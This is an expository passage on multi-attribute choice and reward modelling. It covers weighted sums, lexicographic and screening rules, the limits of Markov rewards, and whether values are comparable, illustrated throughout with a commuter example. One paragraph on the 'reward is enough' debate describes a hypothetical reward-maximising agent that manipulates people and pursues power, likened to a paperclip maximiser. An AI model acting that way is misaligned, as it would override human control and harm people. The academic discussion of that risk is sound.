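Decision analysts use "value function" for a function that only has to rank outcomes known for certain, and "utility function" for one whose expected value also ranks gambles. Abbas explains that a person who faces no uncertainty needs only a value function, and that any transformation of it that keeps the order works just as well.

This freedom makes the additive and multiplicative forms hard to distinguish. In the two-attribute example k is 1.25, so the product form is 1 + 1.25u = (1 + 0.5x)(1 + 0.5y). Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log(1 + 0.5x) + log(1 + 0.5y), which ranks all trips with certain outcomes exactly as before. The balanced trip still ranks first, but now because the first half of each scale counts for more than the second. So a modeller who lets the scales curve and sees only choices between trips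 with certain outcomes cannot tell whether these two attributes interact.

Choices between gambles can distinguish a sum from a product when both rank certain outcomes the same way, but those choices also reflect the person's attitude to risk. Abbas describes someone who values two years' income as this year's amount plus a discounted amount for next year, which is a sum. If that person is exponentially risk-averse, the utility function becomes a product of one term for each year. The commuter's choice of coin could likewise reflect how she feels about risking a very bad morning, even if approval is no more pleasant to her on an easy ride.

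A modeller may also want the numbers to measure how strongly the commuter prefers one trip to another. With three or more attributes, preferential independence among all groups of them guarantees that some additive value function ranks the options correctly. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, explain why this is not enough to measure strength of preference. In their example, a person values a life by multiplying its quality, the square root of its length in years, and a term for consumption. Quality runs from 0.2 to 1.0, and if an analyst asks which quality lies halfway between these in value, the natural answer is 0.6.

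The additive function that ranks lives correctly has a different midpoint for quality, 0.447. Starting from 50 years, this person would give up 40 of them to raise quality from 0.2 to 0.447, and would also give up 40 to raise it from 0.447 to 1.0. An analyst who used 0.6 as the midpoint and added up the attributes could rank some lives wrongly.

*Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (Dyer and Sarin, 1979) gives two further conditions that together justify the natural answer. Difference consistency requires that if someone prefers A to B and B to C, then going from C to A is a bigger improvement than going from C to B. Difference independence requires that an improvement in one attribute is the same size whatever the levels of the others. Difference independence fails in the example because better health is a bigger improvement in a longer life. For the commuter, the question is whether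 a good seat would improve an easy trip as much as it would improve a hard one.

Some theorists think such questions have no clear meaning, because no choice corresponds to judging one improvement bigger than another. The economist Mark Machina wrote that he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant". One reply is to measure improvements in money, which makes the question clearer. If a doctor is indifferent between a job in Los Angeles at $100,000 and an equally prestigious one in Ann Arbor at $120,000, with both salaries adjusted for living costs, then living in Los Angeles rather than Ann Arbor is worth $20,000 to her. But an analyst can add up such prices only if the $20,000 would be the same at any salary and any level of prestige, and Smith and Dyer point out that this again assumes difference independence.

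A transformation that preserved the commuter's ranking could still change every percentage the logit rule gives, so forecasters have a practical reason to care about more than the ranking.

### Whether costs subtract or scale down

Psychologists face the same issue when they ask how people combine a cost, such as effort or pain, with a benefit. Talmi and Pine's *How Costs Influence Decision Values for Mixed Outcomes* (2012) contrasts the dominant additive model, which subtracts the cost from the reward, with several models in which the two interact. One of these divides the reward by the cost, much as models of impatience divide it by delay.

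Suppose a reward is worth 10 and the effort it takes has a cost of 5. Subtracting the cost from the reward gives a value of 5, and so does dividing the reward by (1 + 0.2 × cost). If the reward rises to 12, subtraction gives 7 but division gives 6, because under division the effort halves the person's sensitivity to reward. If the reward falls to 0, subtraction gives −5 and division gives 0. Talmi and Pine recommend testing for both differences: whether a cost changes sensitivity to reward, and whether an option with a cost and no reward has a negative value.

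Experiments disagree about whether effort is subtracted from reward or divides it. Starlings that could either walk to a small meal or fly to a larger one chose as if they subtracted the energy they spent, and a model based on the ratio of benefit to energy spent did worse. In an experiment by Prevost and colleagues, people could wait or exert themselves for a longer look at an erotic picture, and a model in which effort divided the reward described their choices well. Every trial offered some reward, though, so the experiment could not show whether effort alone had a negative value. Kurniawan and colleagues found no interaction between effort and reward, but their analysis could have missed a nonlinear one.

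The best evidence for scaling down comes from studies of pain. Talmi and colleagues paired small sums of money with electric shocks, and found that painful shocks made people less sensitive to the money. Park and colleagues replicated the result, but the effect disappeared from their analysis of people's choices when they modelled the value of money as a curve instead of a straight line. As with the commuter's certain trips, a curved scale explained the choices as well as an interaction did, although the brain scans still supported an interaction.

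Subtraction therefore seems a reasonable starting point for effort. DellaVigna and Pope's model of key-pressing subtracts a term for effort and predicted the results of two treatments well, although they did not compare it with a model that divides by effort. A modeller could test which form fits the commuter by offering her two equally steep cycle routes, only one of which passes her colleagues. If effort is subtracted, the steepness cancels out, and she should favour the route past her colleagues as often as she would if both routes were flat. If effort scales approval down, her preference for that route should weaken as both get steeper.

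### Rules that refuse some trades

All the rules so far are compensatory, which means that enough of one attribute can make up for a lack of another. A strict lexicographic rule is not. The person compares options on the most important attribute and looks at the next only if there is a tie, as when putting words in alphabetical order. If ease came first for the commuter, she would drive, just as if she cared about nothing else. (Such strict priorities are also hard to reproduce with a single reward, because no finite weight on ease can guarantee its priority when differences in ease can be arbitrarily small.)

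Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, studied a more plausible version in which small differences count as ties. An employer might choose the more intelligent of two applicants unless their IQ scores are within 3 points, and otherwise choose the more experienced. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cat have scores of 120, 122 and 124, and three, two and one years of experience. The employer prefers Ann to Bob and Bob to Cat, but Cat to Ann. A model that gives each applicant one fixed value cannot reproduce this cycle, whether it adds or multiplies the attributes.

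Tversky looked for such circles with five gambles. The chance of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 as the prize fell from $5 to $4. After a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students, he kept the eight whose choices suggested the pattern and had them compare every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six of the eight chose in circles, all in the predicted direction. One student chose the larger prize in 75 to 85 per cent of comparisons between neighbouring gambles, but chose the $5 gamble over the $4 one only 15 per cent of the time.

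The students in Tversky's experiment were a selected group, and people's choices vary from day to day, which makes it hard to prove that preferences are truly circular. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data and argued that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences was still lacking.

*Testing lexicographic semiorders as models of decision making* (Birnbaum, 2010) tested the rule in other ways. Someone who chose by the lowest prize alone would prefer a 10 per cent chance of $98, and otherwise $20, to an 11 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. The same person would also have to prefer a 10 per cent chance of $22, and otherwise $20, to a 99 per cent chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. Birnbaum also tested whether two improvements, each too small to change a choice, could change it together, which no lexicographic rule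 allows. In his four experiments most people did combine attributes in this way, and few individuals fitted any lexicographic rule. This is strong evidence about gambles for money, but commuters might still use such a rule for trips. A choice that stays the same however much the lower-ranked attributes change would be a sign that they do.

In *Elimination by aspects* (1972), Tversky proposed a rule in which the order of attributes varies by chance. A person picks a desirable feature, or aspect, with a probability proportional to its importance, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats until one option remains. The commuter might think first of comfort one morning, discard the bicycle and the bus, and drive. On another morning she might start with approval and discard the car.

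Kohli and Jedidi (2015) showed that the logit model is a special case of elimination by aspects. Choices that fit the logit model therefore can't be evidence against elimination by aspects, and evidence for elimination by aspects has to come from cases where the two models predict different choices. Suppose the commuter is equally likely to cycle or drive, and then gets a second, almost identical bicycle. If cycling and driving are equally important aspects, elimination by aspects predicts that she will still drive half the time and split the other half between the bicycles. The simple logit model, with equal utilities, predicts that she will choose each of the three options a third of the time. If she still drives about half the time, that favours elimination by aspects over the simple logit model, although other models can also produce this result.

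A recent proposal lies between full compensation and none. In *A Minimal Model of Bounded Trade-Off Screening in Multi-Attribute Choice*, Dubey, Sarkar and Ramamoorthy (2026) suggest that people compare two options by the largest gain and the largest loss. A person prefers the new option only if

largest gain > M × largest loss

where M sets how much the gain must outweigh the loss. Compared with the bicycle, the bus gains 0.6 in ease and loses 0.4 in approval. With M at 1.2 the commuter prefers the bus, since 0.6 is more than 0.48. With M at 2 she does not, and she does not prefer the bicycle either, so the basic rule leaves her choice open. The rule also has no weights, so everything depends on how the modeller scales the attributes. Stretching the approval scale would make the same loss look larger.

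So far, the support for this model comes from simulation. Dubey and colleagues simulated choices with known values of M between 0.5 and 3 and recovered those values with an average error of 0.038. This shows that researchers could estimate M from suitable data, but not that anyone chooses this way. Dubey and colleagues predict that people will reject lopsided trades even when a weighted sum favours them, and that M will vary with the situation. A multiplicative utility function can also penalise lopsided options, so confirming the first prediction would not distinguish the two models. A sharper test would change an attribute that is neither the largest gain nor the largest loss, such as comfort when the commuter compares the bus with the bicycle. If better seats raised the bus's comfort from 0.4 to 0.8, a weighted sum would make her more likely to take the bus, whereas the screening rule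 predicts no change.

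## When one reward can replace several attributes

The rules in the previous section combine the attributes of a single trip. A reward must also add up over many trips, which puts further conditions on the commuter's preferences. Bowling, Martin and their co-authors found exactly which preferences can be represented by a Markov reward, which depends only on the present situation and action.

### Five conditions on preferences

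Bowling and colleagues define a history as everything an agent observed and did, in order. The commuter's history might be rain and the bus on Monday, then sun and the bicycle on Tuesday. They treat the commuter's goals as preferences among histories and gambles on them. These preferences must meet five conditions, four of which come from von Neumann and Morgenstern.

Completeness means that, given any two gambles, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Real people may not always be able to compare gambles this way. Transitivity means that if she likes driving at least as much as the bus, and the bus at least as much as cycling, then she likes driving at least as much as cycling. Tversky's employer, who preferred Ann to Bob, Bob to Cat and Cat to Ann, violates transitivity. *LEMUR* treats such cycles as a separate problem from having several objectives, and mentions preference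 models that allow cycles by no longer representing preferences with a single number.

Independence requires her to ignore whatever two gambles have in common when she chooses between them. If she prefers driving to taking the bus, she must also prefer a coin toss between driving and cycling to a coin toss between taking the bus and cycling, because both tosses give the same chance of cycling.

Continuity means that there is always a break-even gamble. With totals of 0.58 for the car, 0.57 for the bus and 0.52 for the bicycle, she is indifferent between a certain bus ride and a gamble with a five-in-six chance of the car and a one-in-six chance of the bicycle. Someone who refused any gamble that might result in the bicycle, however small the chance, would violate continuity.

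These four conditions already guarantee a kind of reward, because they give every history a utility. The modeller can define today's reward as the utility of the history up to today minus the utility of the history up to yesterday. The daily rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history.

Suppose the commuter feels better about any week in which she cycles at least once, and this adds 0.3 to the sum of the daily totals. We ignore the effect of cycling on her fitness. Her best week has one ride and four drives, and is worth 3.14. A week of five drives is worth 2.90, as is a week of five rides. Under the definition above, her first ride of the week earns a reward of 0.82 and every later ride earns 0.52, so the reward depends on what she did earlier in the week.

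Adding up fixed daily rewards for riding and driving cannot produce this ranking. If one ride is better than none, a ride must have a higher reward than a drive, so five rides would be better still.

The fifth condition rules out this kind of dependence on the past. Bowling and colleagues call it temporal γ-indifference, where γ is a discount factor. Let t be a day's experience, and let A and B be two possible futures. The commuter must be indifferent between these two gambles:

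- t followed by A with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise B alone
- t followed by B with probability 1/(1 + γ), and otherwise A alone

If γ is 1, both gambles are coin tosses, and the condition means that she does not mind which of the two futures the extra day delays. More generally, putting the same day in front of any two futures must multiply the difference in their values by γ. A drive is worth 0.06 more than a ride, so if γ is 0.9, a bus trip followed by a drive must be worth 0.054 more than a bus trip followed by a ride.

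The theorem is that preferences meet all five conditions if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount factor γ such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every day t and every later history h, where the average value of u ranks gambles as the person does. The formula follows quickly from the fifth condition if B is an empty history with a utility of zero. The discount factor lies between 0 and 1, may differ from one kind of day to another, and comes from the preferences themselves. A modeller could work it out from the commuter's break-even gambles. If these showed that one bus day was worth 0.57 and two in a row were worth 1.083, the discount factor for a bus day would be 1.083/0.57 − 1, or 0.9.

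The preferences of the commuter who wants one ride a week violate the fifth condition. If she has not cycled by Friday, she would rather ride than drive (0.82 against 0.58), but if she has, she would rather drive (0.58 against 0.52). An earlier ride reverses her preference between two futures, whereas a discount factor can only shrink the difference between their values. The remedy, as with her fitness in the earlier example, is to include in each morning's description whether she has cycled that week. This makes her reward Markov without changing her preferences.

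Going from histories to policies requires a further assumption. Bowling and colleagues assume that she prefers one policy to another if, from some day onwards, she always prefers the histories it has produced so far to those the other has produced. Abel and Ho call this view natural but say that others are possible.

### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered a designer who has a task in mind and wants a Markov reward that expresses it. The task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories of a fixed length. For each kind of task, they found examples that no Markov reward expresses.

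One of their examples, an either-or task, can easily be adapted to the commuter. Suppose half of all mornings are wet, and she wants to use both her bicycle and her bus pass. She could cycle on dry mornings and take the bus on wet ones, or do the reverse, but always cycling and always taking the bus are both unacceptable. The two acceptable plans together contain each pairing of weather and transport once, and so do the two unacceptable plans. Both pairs of plans must therefore have the same combined reward, so the acceptable plans cannot both be better than the unacceptable ones.

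In another of their examples, two policies differ only in a situation that never arises, so no reward can make one better than the other. Bowling and colleagues do not count this as a failure of reward, because the two policies produce identical histories and there is no basis for preferring one.

To see how common the problem is, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, a suitable reward existed for some sets but not all. It existed less often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Random tasks may not resemble people's goals, so we can't infer from these results how often the problem would affect a real commuter.

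Their algorithm is more useful in practice because, given a task and a small enough environment, it either finds a reward that expresses the task or shows that there is none. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even if no single reward works in all of them. A modeller who fits a reward to the commuter in one city therefore can't assume that it will express the same goal in another city.

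### Why a weighted sum is often the only possibility

Bowling and colleagues' conditions are hard to check against a particular rule for trading off attributes. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a result that is easier to apply. Suppose an agent gets a separate reward for each objective, and a rule ranks policies by their expected discounted totals on those rewards. If a single Markov reward gives the same ranking, so does some fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards.

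This follows from how expected totals average. If the commuter tosses a coin once to choose between two plans, her expected total on each attribute is halfway between the two plans' totals, and so is her expected total reward. If two plans have the same total on every attribute, the rule must also rank them equally. A total reward that averages in this way and depends only on the attribute totals must be a weighted sum of them, plus perhaps a constant. The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem in 1955 about combining the preferences of several people, and Skalse and Abate extended the idea to policies.

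They then looked at four rules that are not weighted sums, and found that a single reward can express them only in special cases.

| Rule | How the commuter would rank plans | When a single reward still works |
|---|---|---|
| Lexicographic | By ease, with approval breaking ties | Her attributes rank all plans the same way, in opposite ways, or not at all |
| Worst-case | By the lower of average ease and average approval | One attribute is the lowest for every plan |
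| Threshold-counting | By how many targets a plan meets, such as 0.4 for ease and 0.5 for approval | No target separates one plan from another |
| Constrained | By approval, provided that average ease is at least 0.5 | Both attributes rank plans alike, every plan meets the limit, or no plan exceeds it |

Plans can be compared by their average scores per morning. Always cycling scores 0.1 for ease and 1.0 for approval, and always driving scores 0.9 and 0.1. Picking one of the two at random each morning, with equal probability, averages 0.5 and 0.55. Under the worst-case rule, cycling and driving both score 0.1 and the mixture scores 0.5. Under the threshold rule, cycling and driving each meet one target and the mixture meets both. A weighted sum can't reproduce these two rules, because it always scores the mixture halfway between cycling and driving, and so never above both. It can't reproduce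 the lexicographic rule either, for the reason given in the previous section, that no finite weight can guarantee strict priority.

Constrained objectives are perhaps the most common of these, since people often want as much as possible of one thing while keeping another within a limit. If the commuter wants the most approval she can get with an average ease of at least 0.5, her best plan is to cycle on one morning in three and take the bus on the others, which averages 0.5 for ease and 0.73 for approval. Weights of 0.4 on ease and 0.6 on approval give the bicycle and the bus the same score, 0.64, but always cycling then scores as well as the mixture. With any other weights, either always cycling or always taking the bus scores higher than the mixture.

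*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) describes this difference generally. A constrained goal may require an agent to choose at random, but for any single reward, some non-random policy is at least as good as every other policy.

Bowling and colleagues show that constrained objectives can break both independence and continuity. The commuter prefers always taking the bus to always cycling, because cycling fails the limit on ease. An equal mixture of taking the bus and driving averages 0.8 for ease and 0.35 for approval, while an equal mixture of cycling and driving averages 0.5 and 0.55. Both mixtures meet the limit, so she violates independence by preferring the one with cycling, which has higher approval.

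Her preferences violate continuity, because no gamble between her best plan and always cycling is exactly as good to her as always driving. Her best plan is exactly at the limit, so any chance of always cycling takes the gamble below the limit and makes it worse than always driving. With no chance of always cycling, the gamble is the same as her best plan, which she prefers to always driving.

Skalse and Abate's result assumes that the single reward must use the same situations, actions and discount factor as the separate rewards, and must reproduce the whole ranking of policies. If the modeller adds the commuter's past rides to the description of each morning, the theorem no longer rules out a reward based on them. If only the best policy matters, and that policy always takes the same action in the same situation, a reward of 1 for following it and 0 for anything else is enough.

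Skalse and Abate require the reward to rank all policies correctly because training an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. Forecasters who use the logit rule have a similar reason to look beyond the best option, since the rule predicts choices from the utility of every option.

The theorem also covers only rules that combine totals over time. A modeller who applies the worst-case rule to all three attributes of each trip separately gives the bicycle and the car 0.1 each and the bus 0.4. These scores are ordinary Markov rewards, as are daily scores from the multiplicative form in the previous section. Before ruling out a single reward, the modeller needs to ask whether the commuter cares about balance within each trip or over the whole year.

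Skalse and Abate found similar limits for attitudes to risk. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can have a total that equals the logarithm, or any other curved function, of the original reward's total across all possible histories. Daily rewards therefore can't always represent a person's caution about her total over a year. Bowling and colleagues note that adding past rewards to the description of the situation can solve this problem.

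A single reward is also limited in expressing preferences about what an agent could do, as opposed to what it does. The commuter may want to be able to get home quickly if her child falls ill, even on days when the child stays well. A modeller who knows the town could list the places from which she can get home quickly and reward her for staying in them. But except in trivial cases, no single reward would express this wish in every town.

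An earlier version of Skalse and Abate's paper, titled *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, presented these results as a disproof. Bowling and colleagues describe constrained objectives as goals that do not always meet their conditions, so the hypothesis still holds for the goals that do. The two papers disagree more about what should count as a goal than about the mathematics. Whether a limit on effort counts as a goal matters little to a modeller, who should include the limit if the commuter has one.

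Some researchers have instead changed the conditions. Melvin Hausner dropped the continuity requirement in 1953 and obtained utilities with several dimensions, and *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic framework for lexicographic rewards.

### The procrastinator

A single reward may be unable to replace several attributes, even when they are combined in a weighted sum, if the attributes have different discount factors. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes someone who chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, because future play means little to this person today. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later. The value of a plan is its value in play plus its value in work.

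| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Seen from today, play is worth more than work on the first day (0.5 against 0.3) but less on the second (0.25 against 0.27) and every later day. When tomorrow comes, it counts as the first day, so play is again worth more (0.5 against 0.3). Someone who plans afresh each morning therefore puts off work every time and never stops playing, which is the worst plan in the table. The commuter would be in the same position if the rewards of driving were like those of play and the health benefits of cycling were like the rewards of work.

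Neither objective is irrational by itself, since each has a Markov reward and a constant discount factor. Pitis proves that the problem comes from combining them. He requires the combined preference to meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and two more. The first, dynamic consistency, means that what the person wants today for tomorrow is what she will want tomorrow. The second, Pareto indifference, means that if two prospects are equally good for every objective, they are equally good overall. Pitis also requires that every objective can affect the result and that the method works for any set of objectives. When there are at least three policies that are not mixtures of one another, no Markov way of combining the objectives meets all these requirements.

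The proof starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum with fixed weights. Dynamic consistency then requires the combined discount factor to equal the discount factor of each objective. For the procrastinator, the combined factor would have to equal both 0.5 and 0.9, which is impossible. If both objectives had the same discount factor, a fixed weighted sum would work.

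Pitis solves this problem by letting the weights depend on the past. After each day, the weight on each objective is multiplied by that objective's discount factor. On the second day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9, so play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, the same values the person gave them the day before. The person therefore starts work as planned. To make the reward Markov again, the modeller adds one number per objective to the description of the situation to track how far its weight has shrunk. This takes far less memory than storing a complete history.

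The drawback of this remedy is that the first day's preferences determine what happens on every later day. Pitis thinks this is a poor way to treat later generations or people whose preferences change. He proposes a compromise in which the influence of past preferences gradually fades. In one simulation, a person comes to value occasional play. When the weight on past preferences fades slowly, she plays once, works for 50 days, and then plays every tenth day. Judged by her first-day preferences, this is worth 3.198, almost as much as the 3.200 for playing once and then working forever.

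### Whether reward is enough

These results are less directly relevant to a well-known dispute about intelligence than one might expect. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that we can explain intelligence and its associated abilities as means of obtaining reward. For example, a squirrel that wants to avoid hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to find them again, and social skill to stop other squirrels stealing them. The paper's main artificial example is AlphaZero, a program that acquired many different skills while learning to play Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing.

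Silver and colleagues distinguish this proposal from the reward hypothesis, which says that a reward can express any goal. Their proposal requires only that pursuing some rewards leads to intelligence, so a proof that no Markov reward expresses the commuter's limit on effort does not refute it. But they also say that a single reward can represent attitudes to risk and weighted combinations of objectives, and Vamplew and colleagues dispute this supporting claim.

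Vamplew and colleagues object that weighted sums cannot select some good compromises. Suppose the commuter's bus is replaced by a tram that scores 0.45 for ease and 0.55 for approval. Neither the bicycle nor the car beats the tram on both attributes, yet no weights make the tram the best option. At weights of 0.53 for ease and 0.47 for approval, for example, the bicycle and the car both score about 0.52 and the tram scores 0.50. Someone who dislikes a very bad score on either attribute might still choose the tram.

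This is a good objection to weighted sums, but a single reward for each trip need not be a weighted sum. The lower of the two scores is 0.45 for the tram and 0.1 for each of the others, so a reward equal to the lower score would favour the tram. The objection is stronger when the compromise is between totals over time, where Skalse and Abate's theorem applies.

Each side also claims that its approach is the general one. Silver and colleagues argue that a solution to the general problem of maximising reward also solves special cases, including learning with several objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is a special case, a list of rewards with one entry. Their reply is correct by definition, but an agent with a list of rewards still needs a rule for choosing when the rewards conflict. If that rule is a fixed weighted sum, the two approaches express the same goals.

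Vamplew and colleagues argue that evolution selects for reproduction, but that animals pursue food, water, company and sex, with no single primary objective. Some brain regions may compare these on a common scale, but the weight given to each changes. Food, for example, is worth more to a hungry animal. The evidence for several drives is convincing, but it does not rule out representing them with a single reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* points out that a fixed function can combine several drives into one number, and that the description of the situation can include whatever changes their weights, such as hunger. The same paper reports that artificial agents with several competing "selves" did better in complex, changing environments than agents with a single reward. This suggests that separate rewards can help an agent learn, even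 where one reward could express the same goal.

Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with one external reward might develop several internal ones, much as evolution produced animals with several drives. They think building in separate rewards from the start is more practical, partly because people usually find these easier to specify than a single number that covers everything. They also agree that a single reward could produce some abilities, such as imitation, but doubt that it could explain the full complexity of human language, in which a speaker may want to persuade someone without losing their trust. The argument about language is weaker, because a single reward could include the long-term value of trust.

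Vamplew and colleagues' remaining objection is about safety. Silver and colleagues suggest that an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might learn to persuade people to help it, develop new technologies, or build a corporation. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that enslaves humanity to make more paperclips. They prefer an agent with several explicit objectives, so that people can see which trade-off it made and correct it. This is a reason not to build an agent with a single simple reward, but it doesn't show that such an agent would lack intelligence, since the danger they describe depends on the agent being very capable.

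### Goals and behaviour

Psychologists have found many ways people's choices violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person's goals are distinct from the behaviour she uses to pursue them. Their theorem assumes only that she could express her goals rationally, so her mistakes do not refute it.

This reply is good enough for a designer. Someone who builds a travel assistant for the procrastinating commuter could ask her which plan she would choose on reflection, and reward the assistant for helping her follow it. But a transport planner who wants to know how many cars will be on the road needs to predict what she will do, and she will drive every day while intending to start cycling the next day.

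The planner could fit a Markov reward to her behaviour rather than to her goals. A higher reward for driving than for cycling would reproduce every trip she has made so far. But suppose her employer offers to take back her parking space from tomorrow, which would force her to cycle. The fitted reward predicts that she will refuse. A model with separate values and discount factors for driving and cycling predicts that she will accept if she realises that she would otherwise keep driving. This is because one last drive followed by cycling is worth 3.20 to her, while driving forever is worth only 1.00.

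## Whether every pair of attributes has a trade-off rate

The commuter's weights imply that she would give up 0.75 units of approval for one more unit of ease. A modeller can calculate such a rate from any set of weights, but this does not show that the commuter has one. If a friend asked how much of her colleagues' respect an easier ride was worth, she might have no answer, and philosophers disagree about what that would mean.

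### No common unit and no ranking

In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), the philosopher Ruth Chang separates two ideas that people often confuse. Two values are incommensurable if no unit measures both, so that nobody can say one thing is 20 units better than another, or three times as good. Two options are incomparable if there is no ranking between them at all. (Other philosophers use these words differently, and some treat them as synonyms.)

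The first idea comes from Greek geometry, where the Pythagoreans discovered that the ratio of a square's diagonal to its side is not a ratio of whole numbers. The diagonal is still longer than the side, so things can be ranked without a common unit of this kind. Similarly, the commuter might rank the car above the bus and the bus above the bicycle without being able to say by how much. Chang also allows for imprecise units. Derek Parfit, for example, thought that we can compare two poets more precisely than a poet and a historian.

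Options also have to be compared in some particular respect. Two careers may be incomparable for well-being but easy to rank for financial security. Even "life matters more than good food" depends on the situation. Chang describes an emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but, without misjudging the value of life, works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on fine meals.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* argues that a reward function can encode only goals without incomparability or incommensurability, and traces this to completeness, the condition that a person either prefers one of any two gambles or is indifferent between them. Completeness alone rules out only incomparability. Combined with the other conditions on gambles, it also provides a common unit. The commuter is indifferent between the bus and a gamble with a five-in-six chance of the car and otherwise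 the bicycle, so the step from bicycle to bus is five times as large as the step from bus to car. Someone who could rank trips but not gambles on them would have no such unit.

### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument against a complete ranking uses an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone has to choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist (*Incommensurable Values*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

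1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. A slightly improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The slightly improved legal career is not better than the musical one.
4. Therefore the two original careers are not equally good either.

The conclusion follows because whatever is better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. The commuter could be in the same position with the bus and the bicycle. If they were exactly equal for her, slightly softer seats on the bus would make her prefer it, but she may be as torn as before. R. Duncan Luce published a version of the argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, whose work on multi-attribute choice came a decade later.

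The premise that the improved legal career is better than the original is hard to deny. The other two premises depend on the person's sense that neither career is better, which is hard to confirm from behaviour. With the original weights and a consistency parameter of 10, raising the bus's comfort from 0.40 to 0.42 would add 0.006 to its total and about 1.4 percentage points to its share of mornings. Someone who watched the commuter for a year would probably miss the change. A single utility function with some randomness therefore also predicts that small improvements will seem to make no difference, so the argument has to rely on what people judge on reflection.

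### Four explanations of a hard choice

Raz holds that the two careers are incomparable. The usual objection is that a choice between incomparable options can't be rational, since nothing about how they compare could justify it. Raz replies that there are good reasons for each career, so choosing either is reasonable. Amartya Sen's account of maximising supports him, because it requires only that no available option is better than the chosen one. However, this rule could allow a series of swaps that leaves someone worse off.

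Chang instead argues, in *The possibility of parity* (2002), that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative, and their achievements are too different to be exactly equal. Chang imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, with each slightly less creative than the one before, until the last is clearly less creative than Mozart. That last sculptor is comparable with Mozart, and Chang holds that one small difference can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too.

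Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument resembles the puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, although removing all of them does. If "comparable" is vague, the argument's small steps don't establish its conclusion. Chang anticipated the objection and denied that the word is vague, but Elson argues that this defence fails.

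John Broome thinks the vagueness lies in "better than". Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. Likewise, it may be neither true nor false that the bus is better for the commuter. *The small improvement argument* (2008) argues that Raz's kind of example cannot distinguish incomparability from this indeterminacy. Broome's explanation also needs few new assumptions, since everyone already accepts that words are vague. His own argument for it is weaker, because it depends on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples. Parfit thought that some comparisons would stay imprecise even if we knew all the facts and had no vague concepts.

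The remaining possibility is that one career is better, or they are equal, and the person does not know which. The commuter may be torn because she has never cycled through a winter. If so, experience should make the choice easier, and someone who was still torn after years in both careers would be some evidence against this explanation. Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl go further and deny that any two things are incomparable in value. Some of their arguments start from the principle that anything good is better than anything that is not good. *In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to those arguments.

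### Goods that people value in different ways

Elizabeth Anderson argues that something is good if it is rational to take a favourable attitude towards it, and that these attitudes differ in kind. In her view, if comparing the overall value of two goods serves no practical purpose, there is no truth about which is better. She says that a woman who could save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship would ordinarily ask what she owes to her mother and to her friend, rather than which of them is worth more.

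Chang objects that people sometimes have to make comparisons that Anderson considers pointless. Ranking all works of art would be foolish, as Anderson says, but a museum that can afford only one painting has to compare the candidates. The commuter likewise has to choose how to get to work every morning. Anderson may be right that she does not think of respect as something to trade for comfort. That would be a reason not to read the weights as a description of her thoughts, but they could still predict what she does.

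Some rankings need no trade-off rate. Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, define a dimension of value as a genuine and distinct respect in which things can be good or bad and which affects their overall value. They defend the principle that an option is better overall if it is better on one dimension and at least as good on all the others. A bus with softer seats and no other changes is therefore better, whatever weights the attributes have.

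Chang has challenged even this principle, arguing that more pleasure can make a life worse by unbalancing it. Hedden and Muñoz reply that balance is then a dimension too. Suppose that one life scores 50 for both pleasure and meaning, and another scores 100 for pleasure and 50 for meaning. If balance is −2 times the gap between the two scores, the first life scores 0 for balance and the second −100, so the second is no longer at least as good in every respect. They treat cases of too much of a good thing similarly. If the commuter likes a moderately hard ride, the dimension is how close the ride comes to her ideal exertion, not the exertion itself.

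Hedden and Muñoz show that ignoring any attribute on which two options cannot be ranked leads to a contradiction. In a version of their example, three people could each become a professor or a journalist, two lives that nobody can rank. Each plan gives one person a slightly better version of the professor's life.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
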